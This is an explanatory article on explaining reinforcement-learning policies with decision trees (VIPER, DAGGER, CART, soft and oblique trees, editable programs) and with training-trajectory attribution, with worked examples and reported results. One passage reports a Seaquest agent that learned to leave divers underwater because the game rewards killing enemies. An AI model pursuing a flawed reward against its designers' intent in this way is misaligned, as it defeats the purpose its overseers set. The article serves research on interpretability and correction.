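# Explaining reinforcement learning policies with decision trees and with the training trajectories they depend on

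## Reinforcement learning policies and what it means to explain one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Researchers have used it to play Atari games and Go, to control robots and to adjust language models to human preferences. The agent learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. In most current systems, the policy is encoded in the weights of a neural network, where people can't read it directly. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such policies understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from this field.

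One way to explain a policy is to rewrite it as a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. Another is to look for the part of the agent's training experience that a given decision depends on.

### A small grid-world

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a study that re-ran the experiments of an earlier paper, used a board of seven by seven cells. A green goal cell pays +1 and a red lava cell pays −1. The state is the agent's situation at one moment, here the cell it stands in, and the actions are moves to neighbouring cells. After each move the environment sends back a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A trajectory is the record of one run, or part of one, as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. (An observation is what the agent gets to see of the state, which in some tasks is only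 a part.)

The return is the total reward over a run. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for ordinary moves, reaching the goal on the second move is worth 0.9 and reaching it on the sixth is worth about 0.59, so a short path beats a long one.

Now take a cell A with lava directly below it and the goal two steps to its right. Suppose a half-trained policy moves right from A nine times in ten and down once in ten, and always moves right from the cell in between. Three quantities describe its prospects, and Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions:

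- The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Here Q(A, right) = 0.9 and Q(A, down) = −1.
- The value, V(s), is the expected return from s under the policy's own mix of actions. Here V(A) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.71.
- The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Moving right has an advantage of 0.19, and moving down has one of −1.71.

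These two actions in state A differ in value by 1.9. In an open part of the board, six steps from the goal, a step the wrong way adds only two moves if the agent makes no other mistakes, and the difference is only about 0.11. A is therefore a critical state, because one wrong action there loses much of the remaining return. Several methods for explaining agents weight states by this kind of difference.

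In Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, the agent keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available to the agent there, and α is the learning rate. If all estimates start at zero and α = 0.1, the first time the agent steps into the goal, its estimate for that last move rises to 0.1. The estimate for moving right from A stays at zero until the agent next passes through A, when it rises to 0.009. So one record can change a decision elsewhere on the board, but only through other records, which is a large part of why tracing a decision back to its data is hard.

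A table can hold these estimates for 49 cells. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table, as in the Deep Q-Network (DQN). Policy gradient methods, of which Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the best known, adjust the policy directly. They make actions with a positive advantage more likely and other actions less likely.

### Where the data come from

In online reinforcement learning, the agent acts in the environment while it learns, so its data comes from its own changing policy. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Cheng and colleagues say the offline setting matters in healthcare, autonomous driving and industrial control because experimenting there is costly or dangerous.

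Whether an agent learns offline or online determines which explanations from data are possible. Offline, a researcher can delete one trajectory, train again on the rest and compare the two agents, since everything else in the data is the same. Online, deleting an early fall into the lava changes the policy, so the new agent moves differently and collects different experience from then on. Any difference between the two agents may come from the missing record or from the later experience that its removal changed. Several groups had traced behaviour to trajectories in offline settings before *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) brought data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to items in its training data, to online learning. According to the paper, earlier explanations for online agents need a well-developed policy, so they are of little use while the agent is still learning.

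### How a decision tree holds a policy

A decision tree for an agent has tests at its internal nodes and actions at its leaves. As Vos and Verwer (2024) describe in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, a reader starts at the top node, compares the observation with the test there, goes left if the test is true and right if it is false, and repeats this until a leaf gives the action. Every test on the way down is part of the reason for the action, and each leaf covers one region of the state space.

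The usual way to grow a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an algorithm that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. It needs a table of examples, each with some features and a target, and for a policy the features describe a state and the target is the action. CART tries every feature and every threshold, and each candidate divides the examples into a left group L and a right group R. In the regression form that Vos and Verwer use, with a single target, the score of a split is the weighted spread of the targets that remains:

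score = (n_L / n) × variance(L) + (n_R / n) × variance(R)

where n_L and n_R are the sizes of the groups and n is their sum. The algorithm keeps the split with the lowest score, does the same inside each group, and stops when a group is pure or the tree has reached its size limit. Take four examples with one feature, −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the actions left, left, right, right, coded 0, 0, 1, 1. Before any split the variance is 0.25. A threshold between −0.4 and −0.1 brings the score to 0.167. A threshold between −0.1 and 0.2 brings it to zero, so CART takes that one.

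The procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the best split at each step and never revisits it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among its own limitations, since greedy splits may not produce the best tree. In a task that Vos and Verwer call Xor, for example, the right action depends roughly on whether two coordinates fall on the same side of their midpoints. Splitting at either midpoint leaves both groups half one action and half the other, so the score does not improve, although two levels of tests would solve the task completely.

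Balancing a pole on a cart is the field's standard small example. The state has four features: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used VIPER, their method for copying a trained network into a tree, on a version in which the cart must also travel to the right. A tree with three nodes, one test and two leaves, earned the perfect reward of 200. For the plain balancing task, *CDT* (2020) quotes a hand-made rule that also fits into three nodes:

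- Test: is 3 × angle + angular velocity greater than 0?
- If yes, push the cart right.
- If no, push the cart left.

Positive numbers mean "to the right". If the pole leans right and is falling further, the rule pushes the cart right, back underneath the pole. If the pole leans right by 0.05 but is already swinging back at −0.2, the sum is −0.05 and the rule pushes left to slow the swing before the pole overshoots. The tree is called "oblique" because this test combines two features, whereas ordinary CART tests one feature per node.

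Vos and Verwer's own tree for the task uses single-feature tests and has four leaves. It moves the cart toward the side the pole leans to, whether the pole is turning toward that side or away from it. In the example just given, it pushes right, while the three-node rule pushes left. Both rules balance the pole, so a tree that matches a network's score may still act differently from the network in particular states. The tree's fidelity, which is how often it chooses the same action as the network, must therefore be measured separately.

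### What saliency maps leave open

Before decision trees and training data drew much attention, the usual explanation of a policy was a saliency map. When the state is an image, this is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the chosen action. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues made such maps for Atari games by blurring a small area of the frame, measuring how much the network's output changed, and repeating this across the frame. Other methods trace gradients back through the network, or build an attention module into it and show which parts of the input the module weighted most.

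Saulières reproduces an example from Ms. Pac-Man in which the agent moves right and the saliency map highlights Ms. Pac-Man and the pills along the path to the right. This is consistent with the agent pursuing the pills, but also with other explanations, because the map shows where the output is sensitive, not why. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) reports that critics consider saliency insufficient for this reason, citing Atrey and colleagues (2020) on how subjective the conclusions are. Most of the claims in the papers they surveyed either proposed an explanation after someone had looked at the map or started from an explanation and used the map to evaluate it.

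Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, note a separate problem: the features behind one action do not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that saliency can also give people little to act on. For example, a developer who learns that the agent focused on the lava still doesn't know which data to fix.

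### Three questions about one action

Someone who watches the agent move right at cell A might want to know what it will do next and what it would have done in a neighboring cell. They might want to know which features of the state it used, such as its own position or the lava's position. Or they might ask which past experiences led it to avoid the cell below, such as a single fall or a dozen runs that reached the goal.

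Each question has its own test. A claim about what the agent will do is right if it predicts the agent's actions. A claim about features is right if changing the feature changes the action. The natural test for a claim about past experience is to remove that experience, retrain the agent and see whether it acts differently. Passing one test is no evidence of passing the others, since two quite different sets of trajectories could teach the same policy, and the same tree would describe that policy perfectly in both cases.

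Surveys divide the field in roughly these ways but disagree about where trees belong. Milani and colleagues classify trees under feature importance, because the tests on the path to an action show which features led to it. Saulières classifies them as explanations of the whole policy, from which the explanation of a single action follows. Cheng and colleagues call them "model-level" explanations. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, objected that Milani's categories overlap, and sorted methods by the part of the learning problem they explain: the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. The categories do overlap, but this is harmless for trees, because a tree that is itself the policy shows both how the agent behaves and which features its actions depend on. Such a tree contains nothing about training.

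Milani and Cheng both give explanations from training data their own category, which Milani calls "learning process" and Cheng calls "dataset-level". This literature is much smaller than the one on decision trees. Saulières, whose selection of papers stops at 2024, counts 17 works that fit a tree to an existing policy, more than for any other kind of readable substitute. Another ten learn a tree directly, four of them without interpretability as the aim. Only three works look for the states with the greatest effect on training. Later research has moved from single states to whole trajectories because, as *TREX* (2026) explains, an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of experiences, whereas attribution methods for ordinary classifiers look for independent data points.

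### Two uses of a trajectory

Trajectories also appear in a different kind of explanation that is easy to confuse with attribution to training data. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, produces a short summary of a trained agent's behavior for people to watch. It scores each state by the gap between the best and worst Q-values, selects states with large gaps, and shows the moments before and after them. The summary shows how the agent behaves when much is at stake, but not how it came to behave that way. Milani and colleagues described such summaries as drawing on influential experiences from training. *TREX* distinguishes HIGHLIGHTS, which selects from the agent's execution, from attribution methods, which search the training dataset for trajectories responsible for a decision.

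A training trajectory explains where a decision came from only if the agent would have acted differently without it. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) collected runs throughout training and ranked them by the average importance of their states, with extra weight for closeness to the goal. In a lunar landing game, their five top-ranked runs scored 207 on average, against 117 for the runs selected by the plain Q-value gap. When they replayed the best run, forbidding the original action at one state after another, the outcomes got worse. This supports the claim that the chosen path was a good one, but the ranking does not test whether the agent learned anything from that run.

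Research on trees and on training data has produced four approaches to explaining an agent. Bastani and colleagues train a network first and then copy its behaviour into a tree, because networks are easier to train and trees are easier to check. Vos and Verwer train the tree itself as the policy, so there is no separate network for it to misrepresent. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023), Deshmukh and colleagues leave out groups of trajectories, retrain the agent, and attribute a decision to the group whose absence changes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues re-ran this work. *A Snapshot of Influence* scores training records by their gradients, which avoids retraining and therefore suits agents that gather their own data.

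## The case for copying a trained network into a decision tree

The case that Bastani and colleagues make for copying has two halves: networks are easy to train, and trees are easy to check.

The case for copying rests partly on earlier work in model compression, where researchers train a small model to imitate a large one. That work suggested that large networks often do better only because they are easier to train, and that a simpler model can represent much the same function once it has the right outputs to copy. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, a good tree may exist for a task even when training trees on reward fails to find it. A comparison on cart-pole points the same way. Fitted Q-iteration, an older method that repeatedly refits a tree during reinforcement learning, averaged 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs, while copied trees reach 200.

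A decision tree is a finite list of regions with one action each, so standard solvers can check it. Farooq and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* that verifying a neural network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time.

In this argument, the tree replaces the network, so anything proved about the tree holds for the agent. The tree can choose different actions from the network wherever this doesn't reduce performance. If the network keeps running and the tree is used only to explain it, the tree must match the network much more closely, because every difference is an error in the explanation.

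### Why plain imitation fails

The obvious way to make the copy is to run the oracle (the trained network that the tree has to imitate), record each state with the action the oracle took there, and train the tree on this table with CART. The table holds only states that the oracle reached, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) identify as a problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A competent oracle on the grid-world stays away from the lava, so the table may have no rows for the cells along the lava's edge. The tree will eventually make a mistake, and if that leads to one of those cells, it has to extrapolate its next action from cells elsewhere, which may take it further off course.

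Suppose the tree picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the oracle visits, and a run lasts T steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the tree would make about Tε mistakes per run. But the first mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step, so the expected number can grow as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number rises from 0.1 mistakes per run to as many as 10. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that mistakes do grow this fast on some tasks.

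More data from the oracle doesn't help. In one experiment, a controller learned to steer a kart round a track that floats in space. When it learned only from a human driver's laps, it fell off at the same rate however many laps it had, because the laps were all alike and didn't show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the imitator got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data didn't show what to do right next to one.

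Their repair is DAGGER, short for Dataset Aggregation, in which the learner determines the states and the expert supplies the actions. The first round is plain imitation. In each later round, the current learner runs, the expert labels every state that came up with the action it would have taken, the new rows join all the old ones, and a new learner trains on the whole table. With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after fifteen. The guarantee is

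J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + O(1)

where J is the expected total cost of a run and O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the states that the learners themselves reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the later cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Where the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Where one wrong action ends the run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation.

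DAGGER needs an expert that can label any state. This is tedious for a person but trivial for a network, so DAGGER is well suited to copying networks. The labels are only as good as the network, though, and a network may be unreliable in states it rarely met in training. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* when they used trained networks to label random states from a box around the region the networks normally visit. On Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the network made odd decisions in large patches of states that it never reaches in play. The trees copied these decisions too and did poorly at low depths. DAGGER is less exposed to this problem because its states come from actual runs and mostly lie close to those the network itself visits.

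### VIPER line by line

To DAGGER, with the usual error count, every disagreement with the oracle is equally bad. A network trained by Q-learning also contains an estimate of what each mistake would cost, and Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction) to use it. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current tree for M episodes and record the states. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the oracle runs instead.
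2. Label each state with the oracle's action.
3. Add the new pairs of state and action to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training table from this collection, choosing each pair with probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum runs over all actions a.
5. Fit a tree to the new table with CART.

After N rounds, VIPER compares the N trees and keeps the best. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten runs each.

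Only step 4 is new. The oracle always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so V(s) equals that Q-value, and the weight is the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in the state. A state where three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 has a weight of 0.2, since any choice is nearly as good as any other. A state with values of 10, 0 and −5 has a weight of 15, so the new table will have about 75 rows of it for every row of the first state. If a small tree has to put both states in the same leaf and their best actions differ, the leaf gets the second state's best action.

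The weight is a rough guide because it is based on the worst possible mistake. A state whose actions have values of 10, 9.9 and −5 also gets a weight of 15, even if the only mistake the tree is likely to make there lowers the value by 0.1.

Oracles trained by policy gradients have no Q-function, so Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 then produce a gap of about 4.6, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 produce a gap of about 0.3. This gap measures how strongly the network prefers an action, which may or may not match how much reward a mistake would lose. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which aims to turn policies into Prolog rules, uses a different substitute in its VIPER baseline, the margin between the network's two highest action scores. The two substitutes can differ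 greatly when two actions are about equally good and a third is disastrous, because the gap between the best and worst actions is then large while the margin is close to zero. So a recent paper that compares its method with "VIPER" may be using a somewhat different algorithm.

Weighting also doesn't change the labels. When two actions are equally good, the oracle still outputs only one, and the tree has to reproduce it. Nowé (2025), in *When RL and Control meet*, illustrates the problem with a board of 20 by 20 cells, a goal in the top right corner and some mud near the centre. In most cells, up and right are equally good. A rule learner needs many rules if it is given one of the two at random for each cell, but only two if it can accept either: go right until the last column, then go up. A second pass adds exceptions for the cells around the mud.

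### What the performance bound covers

Bastani and colleagues prove their guarantee for Q-DAGGER, which is DAGGER with the weights built into its loss. The proof starts from an exact identity. For each state that the copy visits, take the return that the oracle would lose by making the copy's move once and then carrying on in its own way, V(s) − Q(s, copy's action). In expectation, these losses over a whole run add up to the full difference in return between the oracle and the copy. From this they derive that, with high probability and after enough rounds,

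J(copy) ≤ J(oracle) + Tε + Õ(1)

J is again a cost, here the negative of the expected return, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. The formula no longer contains u, the worst-case gap for the whole task, because ε now weights the error in each state by that state's own gap. In cart-pole, the agent loses all later reward once the pole falls, so u is of order T and DAGGER's bound is of order T², no matter how accurate the copy is when the pole is about to fall. Q-DAGGER's bound stays of order T as long as the copy is accurate at those moments.

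The theorem does not extend to VIPER's trees because it requires a loss that is convex in the policy's parameters, and a decision tree's loss isn't. VIPER refits CART to the accumulated data in every round, which Bastani and colleagues call a heuristic. The theory gives a good reason to weight the states, but only testing and checking a particular tree can justify using it.

They also give an example in which agreement with the oracle is a poor target. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a row of states, with nine on each side, and a run lasts 30 steps. The state at the right end gives a reward of 29.5, and the leftmost state gives none. The highest reward, 30, is in a state below the second state from the left. The oracle moves left for eight steps, then goes down and receives 30.

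A copy that always goes left passes through ten states and agrees with the oracle in nine of them, but it misses the turn and earns 0. A copy that always goes right agrees with the oracle in one state out of ten and earns 29.5. The first copy is therefore better by number of disagreements, but the second is better by sum of losses. Its only loss is 0.5, at the last step to the right, because until then the oracle could still have turned round and reached the 30 in time.

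However, VIPER's sampling weights would not help in this example. They depend on the worst action in each state, and in this task trying to go down in the wrong place ends the run with no reward. Almost every state in the row therefore gets the same weight of 30.

### The results on Pong and cart-pole

These experiments date from 2018. For Atari Pong, the oracle was a DQN that played from the screen image and averaged the maximum score of 21. The tree received a short list of numbers instead, such as the ball's position and velocity and the movement of the paddle. Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given score with VIPER and with plain DAGGER:

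| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

On cart-pole, three nodes were enough for a perfect reward. A solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the extracted tree keeps the pole up for the first ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.

The tenfold saving on Pong may not generalize. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, which presents an extraction method called INTERPRETER, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found that on the original Atari Pong, trees of the same size scored about the same with and without the Q-weights. They suggest this may be because their oracle lacked well-estimated Q-values, because their trees could test two features at once, or because they limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the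 depth. The last explanation seems plausible because resampling removes many harmless states from the table, so a tree with only a depth limit probably stops growing sooner. A cap on leaves would remove that advantage.

### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Bastani and colleagues check a Pong policy for robustness. A policy is robust at a state s₀ to within a distance ε if it picks the same action in every state whose features each differ from those of s₀ by at most ε. Small errors in measuring the ball's position then can't change the decision.

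Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a set of inequalities, one for every test on the way down. For each leaf whose action differs from the action at s₀, a linear program finds the nearest state s that ends up in that leaf. It minimises ε under two conditions:

- s satisfies every test on the path to the leaf.
- |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

The smallest of these distances is the robustness at s₀. Suppose that at s₀ the ball is at height 10 with speed 4, and the tree moves the paddle up. A leaf with the action "down" covers heights of at least 12 and speeds of at most 3. The state in that leaf nearest to s₀ is (12, 3), which differs by 2 in height and by 1 in speed, so the leaf's distance is 2, the larger of the two differences. If every other leaf with a different action is further away, the robustness is 2. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, so the check takes at most 385 small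 linear programs.

Bastani and colleagues ran the robustness check on the tree at five random states, and each run took less than 2.9 seconds. Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also located the nearest change of action only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The larger DAGGER tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state. The Reluplex runs used a separate network trained on the same short list of numbers as the tree, so the comparison is about how hard the two kinds of model are to check. The robustness of the original image-based oracle remained unknown.

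Verifying a tree can also expose faults that a perfect score hides. For example, a solver found a starting state from which a tree with a perfect score in a toy version of Pong would lose. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to its goal after a small disturbance. Both the extracted tree and the network earned full reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only requires that the pole doesn't fall too far. They had to switch to a different oracle, a classical controller with its own stability guarantees. From it they extracted a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf, and they verified a region of stability for the tree in 3.9 seconds.

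Farooq and Iqbal use trees for a harder purpose, which is to learn about networks that stay in use. They work with simulated teams of five to seven drones that send each other messages. CART copies each drone's network into a tree, and a translator turns the trees into input for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a system that moves between states at random. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of held-out cases. Of the 18 properties checked, 16 held, and the calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the 1% limit.

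Because the proofs apply only to the trees, Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks, and the probabilities agreed to within 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence about the networks, but it comes from sampling, which could have estimated the collision rate without a tree. Each tree has about 1,800 internal nodes, so the trees are better suited to a model checker than to a human reader.

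### Soft trees

Each test in a CART tree sends an input down exactly one branch. Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree, published in 2017 for image classification, assigns a probability to each branch instead. Each branching node is a perceptron, which computes a weighted sum of all the features and converts it into a probability of taking one branch. Each leaf holds a probability distribution over the actions. If the sum at the top node is 2, the usual conversion gives 0.88 for one branch and 0.12 for the other. If the next node on the likelier branch splits 0.7 to 0.3, the probability of reaching the leaf on the likelier path is 0.88 × 0.7, or about 0.62.

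Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019) distilled a network that played a Mario game into such trees. They treated the weights at each branching node as a filter over the input, which shows which regions of the state push the decision each way. They described the work as preliminary.

A soft tree has no abrupt jumps, so gradient descent can adjust all its nodes together, while CART fixes one split at a time. As *SkillTree* (2024) notes, ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithms can train it too. But every node weighs every feature and every leaf contributes to the decision, so no single path explains an action. The leaf-by-leaf check above also no longer works, because it depends on hard tests.

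On small tasks, soft trees may have little advantage over hard ones. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fitted soft and hard trees of depths 2 to 9 to about 148,000 decisions of a cart-pole DQN, and trees of both kinds matched the network's perfect score. A standard soft tree also has the same depth on every branch, whether or not the task needs it. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) instead uses trees that can be deeper on one side than on the other.

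### Oblique trees and editable programs

Engelhardt and colleagues keep the hard tests, but each test compares a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold. Their procedure, ITER, resembles DAGGER and does not use Q-values. It starts from 20,000 of the oracle's decisions. In each round it takes 1,000 states from the runs of the best tree so far, has the oracle label them, and trains new trees on all the data collected so far.

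ITER's oblique trees reached the score that counts as a solution on all seven control tasks, at depths between 1 and 7. With single-feature tests, the same procedure failed on two of the tasks at every depth up to ten. One of these was LunarLander, in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. An oblique tree solved it at depth 2, with 31 adjustable numbers against 9,797 in the network. On five of the seven tasks, some oblique tree scored higher than its oracle, and on cart-pole both reached the maximum. Engelhardt and colleagues think a small tree generalises better because it has less freedom to fit accidents of the training data.

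The difficulty is in reading the tests. Their cart-pole tree has only one:

4.904 × position − 0.1829 × velocity + 19.1497 × angle + 1.5203 × angular velocity ≤ −0.0003

The node's weighted sum adds distances to angles and speeds, so it has no physical meaning. Changing one weight at a time and watching the reward showed that the angle was the most important feature and that the cart's velocity made no difference. Judging the features by the size of their weights would have given the same answer for this node, but it did not for many others.

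INTERPRETER is a compromise between the two kinds of test. It allows tests on single features and on differences between two features, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's, which people can picture. The differences were needed on Atari games, where no tree with only single-feature tests came close to the oracle. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the oracle on six of eight games. They failed at Walker2d and Hopper, two simulated walking robots.

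INTERPRETER then writes the tree out as a Python program of if-else statements, which a person can edit, as Kohler and colleagues show in three games. In Seaquest, the player should rescue divers, according to the manual, but the game rewards killing enemies, and the agent had learned to leave the divers under water. Adding one line that sends the submarine up whenever it has a diver on board raised the share of runs with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle. During training that height is almost perfectly correlated with the height of the ball, so the fault is invisible until the opponent stands still. They replaced the paddle's height with the ball's, and the program then coped with a motionless opponent and did no worse in the normal game. Earlier researchers had fixed the same fault by hiding the opponent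 and retraining the network. In Tennis, where no single program matched the oracle, they extracted one program for each side of the net and joined the two with a test of the player's position. The combined program outperformed a single program of the same total size.

These edits are perhaps the best practical argument for extraction. The argument doesn't depend on fidelity, because the edited program is better where it no longer agrees with the network.

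### Trees for several agents

When several agents act together, a tree that copies one agent well can still work poorly with the others. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares two extensions of VIPER. The simpler one, IVIPER, extracts a tree for each agent separately while all the others keep using their networks. This works if only one agent will ever use a tree, but if they all switch, each tree acts alongside partners that behave differently from those it was trained with.

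MAVIPER trains the trees together. All agents collect data using their current trees. The trees then grow in turn, one level at a time, and before each split the algorithm predicts what the other agents' finished trees would do. It drops any training example on which too few of the other agents would act correctly, since one agent's good move is of little use if its partners fail. The sampling weight is still the gap in value between the oracle's action and the worst action, but it is now averaged over everything the other agents might do.

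The difference is clearest in a game where two defenders have to cover two targets, only one of which is real, against an adversary that isn't told which. With trees of depth 4 and a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes and MAVIPER's in 77%. This may be because both of IVIPER's defenders had trees that mostly tested features of the real target, while MAVIPER's defenders each concentrated on a different target. Performance fell when Milani and colleagues removed either the prediction step or the new weights. At depth 6, a single tree playing with expert partners kept at least three quarters of the expert's performance in all three of their environments.

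Another variant, MoËT, fits separate trees to different regions of the state space and combines them. Saulières reports that it beat VIPER on both fidelity and reward. Milani and colleagues judged the difference too small to justify a more complicated policy.

### Extraction methods in 2025 and 2026

VIPER is still a standard baseline, and recent comparisons indicate its limits. In the experiments of *DiPRL* (2026), a method that trains readable programs directly, VIPER's trees matched a PPO network on cart-pole. They scored lower than the network on LunarLander (164 against 283) and on DoorKey (0.55 against 0.97), a grid puzzle in which the agent has to fetch a key and open a door.

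Part of the trouble may come from the features that the trees receive. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* tests this on DoorKey by training CART and VIPER once on the absolute coordinates of the objects and once on their positions relative to the agent. Farooq and Iqbal found that their trees agreed with the drones' networks in 78.2% of cases when given raw observations, and in 97.9% when given 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target.

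Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and prune them. Their main algorithm counts how often the policy passes through each node, removes a batch of the least-visited nodes and runs the smaller tree to measure its reward. If the reward drops too far, it restores the nodes, halves the batch and tries again. The reward checks are necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. VIPER's weights address the same problem of critical states. On the version of LunarLander with continuous actions, the full tree averaged a reward of 237, and a tree with 32 leaves still averaged 206. Performance between those sizes was uneven, with an average of only 138 at 116 leaves, and scores varied widely from run to run.

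Before any pruning, the trees matched their networks on most of the ten tasks. In the discrete version of LunarLander, the tree did much better, earning 233 against the network's 149. The trees clearly failed on two simulated robots, earning 5,023 against the network's 8,898 on HalfCheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic attribute these failures to the cap on the number of leaves.

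Robots of this kind need continuous actions, but an ordinary leaf can hold only one value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the quantization error as the network's action minus the tree's. If the network outputs a force of 0.37 and the leaf holds 0.5, the error is −0.13. The force also jumps whenever the state crosses from one leaf into the next. Adding leaves makes these jumps smaller but the tree longer. A linear formula in each leaf, as in the cart-pole tree that Bastani and colleagues proved stable, lets the force vary smoothly within a region, but the reader must then interpret a formula in every leaf.

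## The case for training the decision tree as the policy itself

If researchers train a decision tree on reward and let it act, the tree cannot misdescribe the agent's actions, because there is no separate model for it to be faithful to.

This argument goes back to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who in 2019 urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. Vos and Verwer (2023) apply it to reinforcement learning in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*. An explanation that captured everything the model does could replace the model, while a simpler one leaves something out and can mislead the person who relies on it. For example, a surrogate tree with 98% fidelity is wrong about one action in fifty, and the reader can't tell which one. Rudin also disputed the common assumption that interpretable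 models have to perform worse.

The tree that Bastani and colleagues extract replaces the network, so it describes the agent exactly, just as a directly trained tree does. The case for direct training over this kind of copying is that it can produce a tree that performs better. A small tree can't do everything a network does, and the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best network. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze in which each move has a 10% chance of ending in the wrong neighbouring cell. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, but a tree needs a depth of 4 to represent it. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. It steers the agent away from a staircase-shaped part of the maze and picks poor actions inside that part, where they do little harm. The depth-2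 tree that matches the best policy most closely might not be this one.

A decision tree that exactly copies an optimal policy can still be larger than necessary, because the task may have another optimal policy that fits in a smaller tree. In one set of experiments, a standard solver produced an optimal policy that did not fit in a tree of depth 5, although another optimal policy for the same task fit in a tree of depth 2.

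### Why trees are hard to train on reward

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which needs the return to change smoothly as the weights change. Suppose a cart-pole tree tests whether the pole's angle is above 0.10, and no state in the current batch has an angle between 0.10 and 0.11. Moving the threshold to 0.11 changes no action, so the gradient is zero. If the threshold moves past a state's angle, the action in that state changes abruptly. The choice of feature is even harder to learn this way, because there is nothing halfway between testing the angle and testing the velocity.

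CART needs no gradients, but it needs a target for each example before it starts. In reinforcement learning, these targets aren't available in advance, because an action's value depends on what the rest of the tree will do later in the run. Conservative Q-Improvement, a 2019 method, grows a tree during learning by adding splits that raise the estimated Q-values. It can't change a split afterwards, so a bad early choice stays at the top of the tree.

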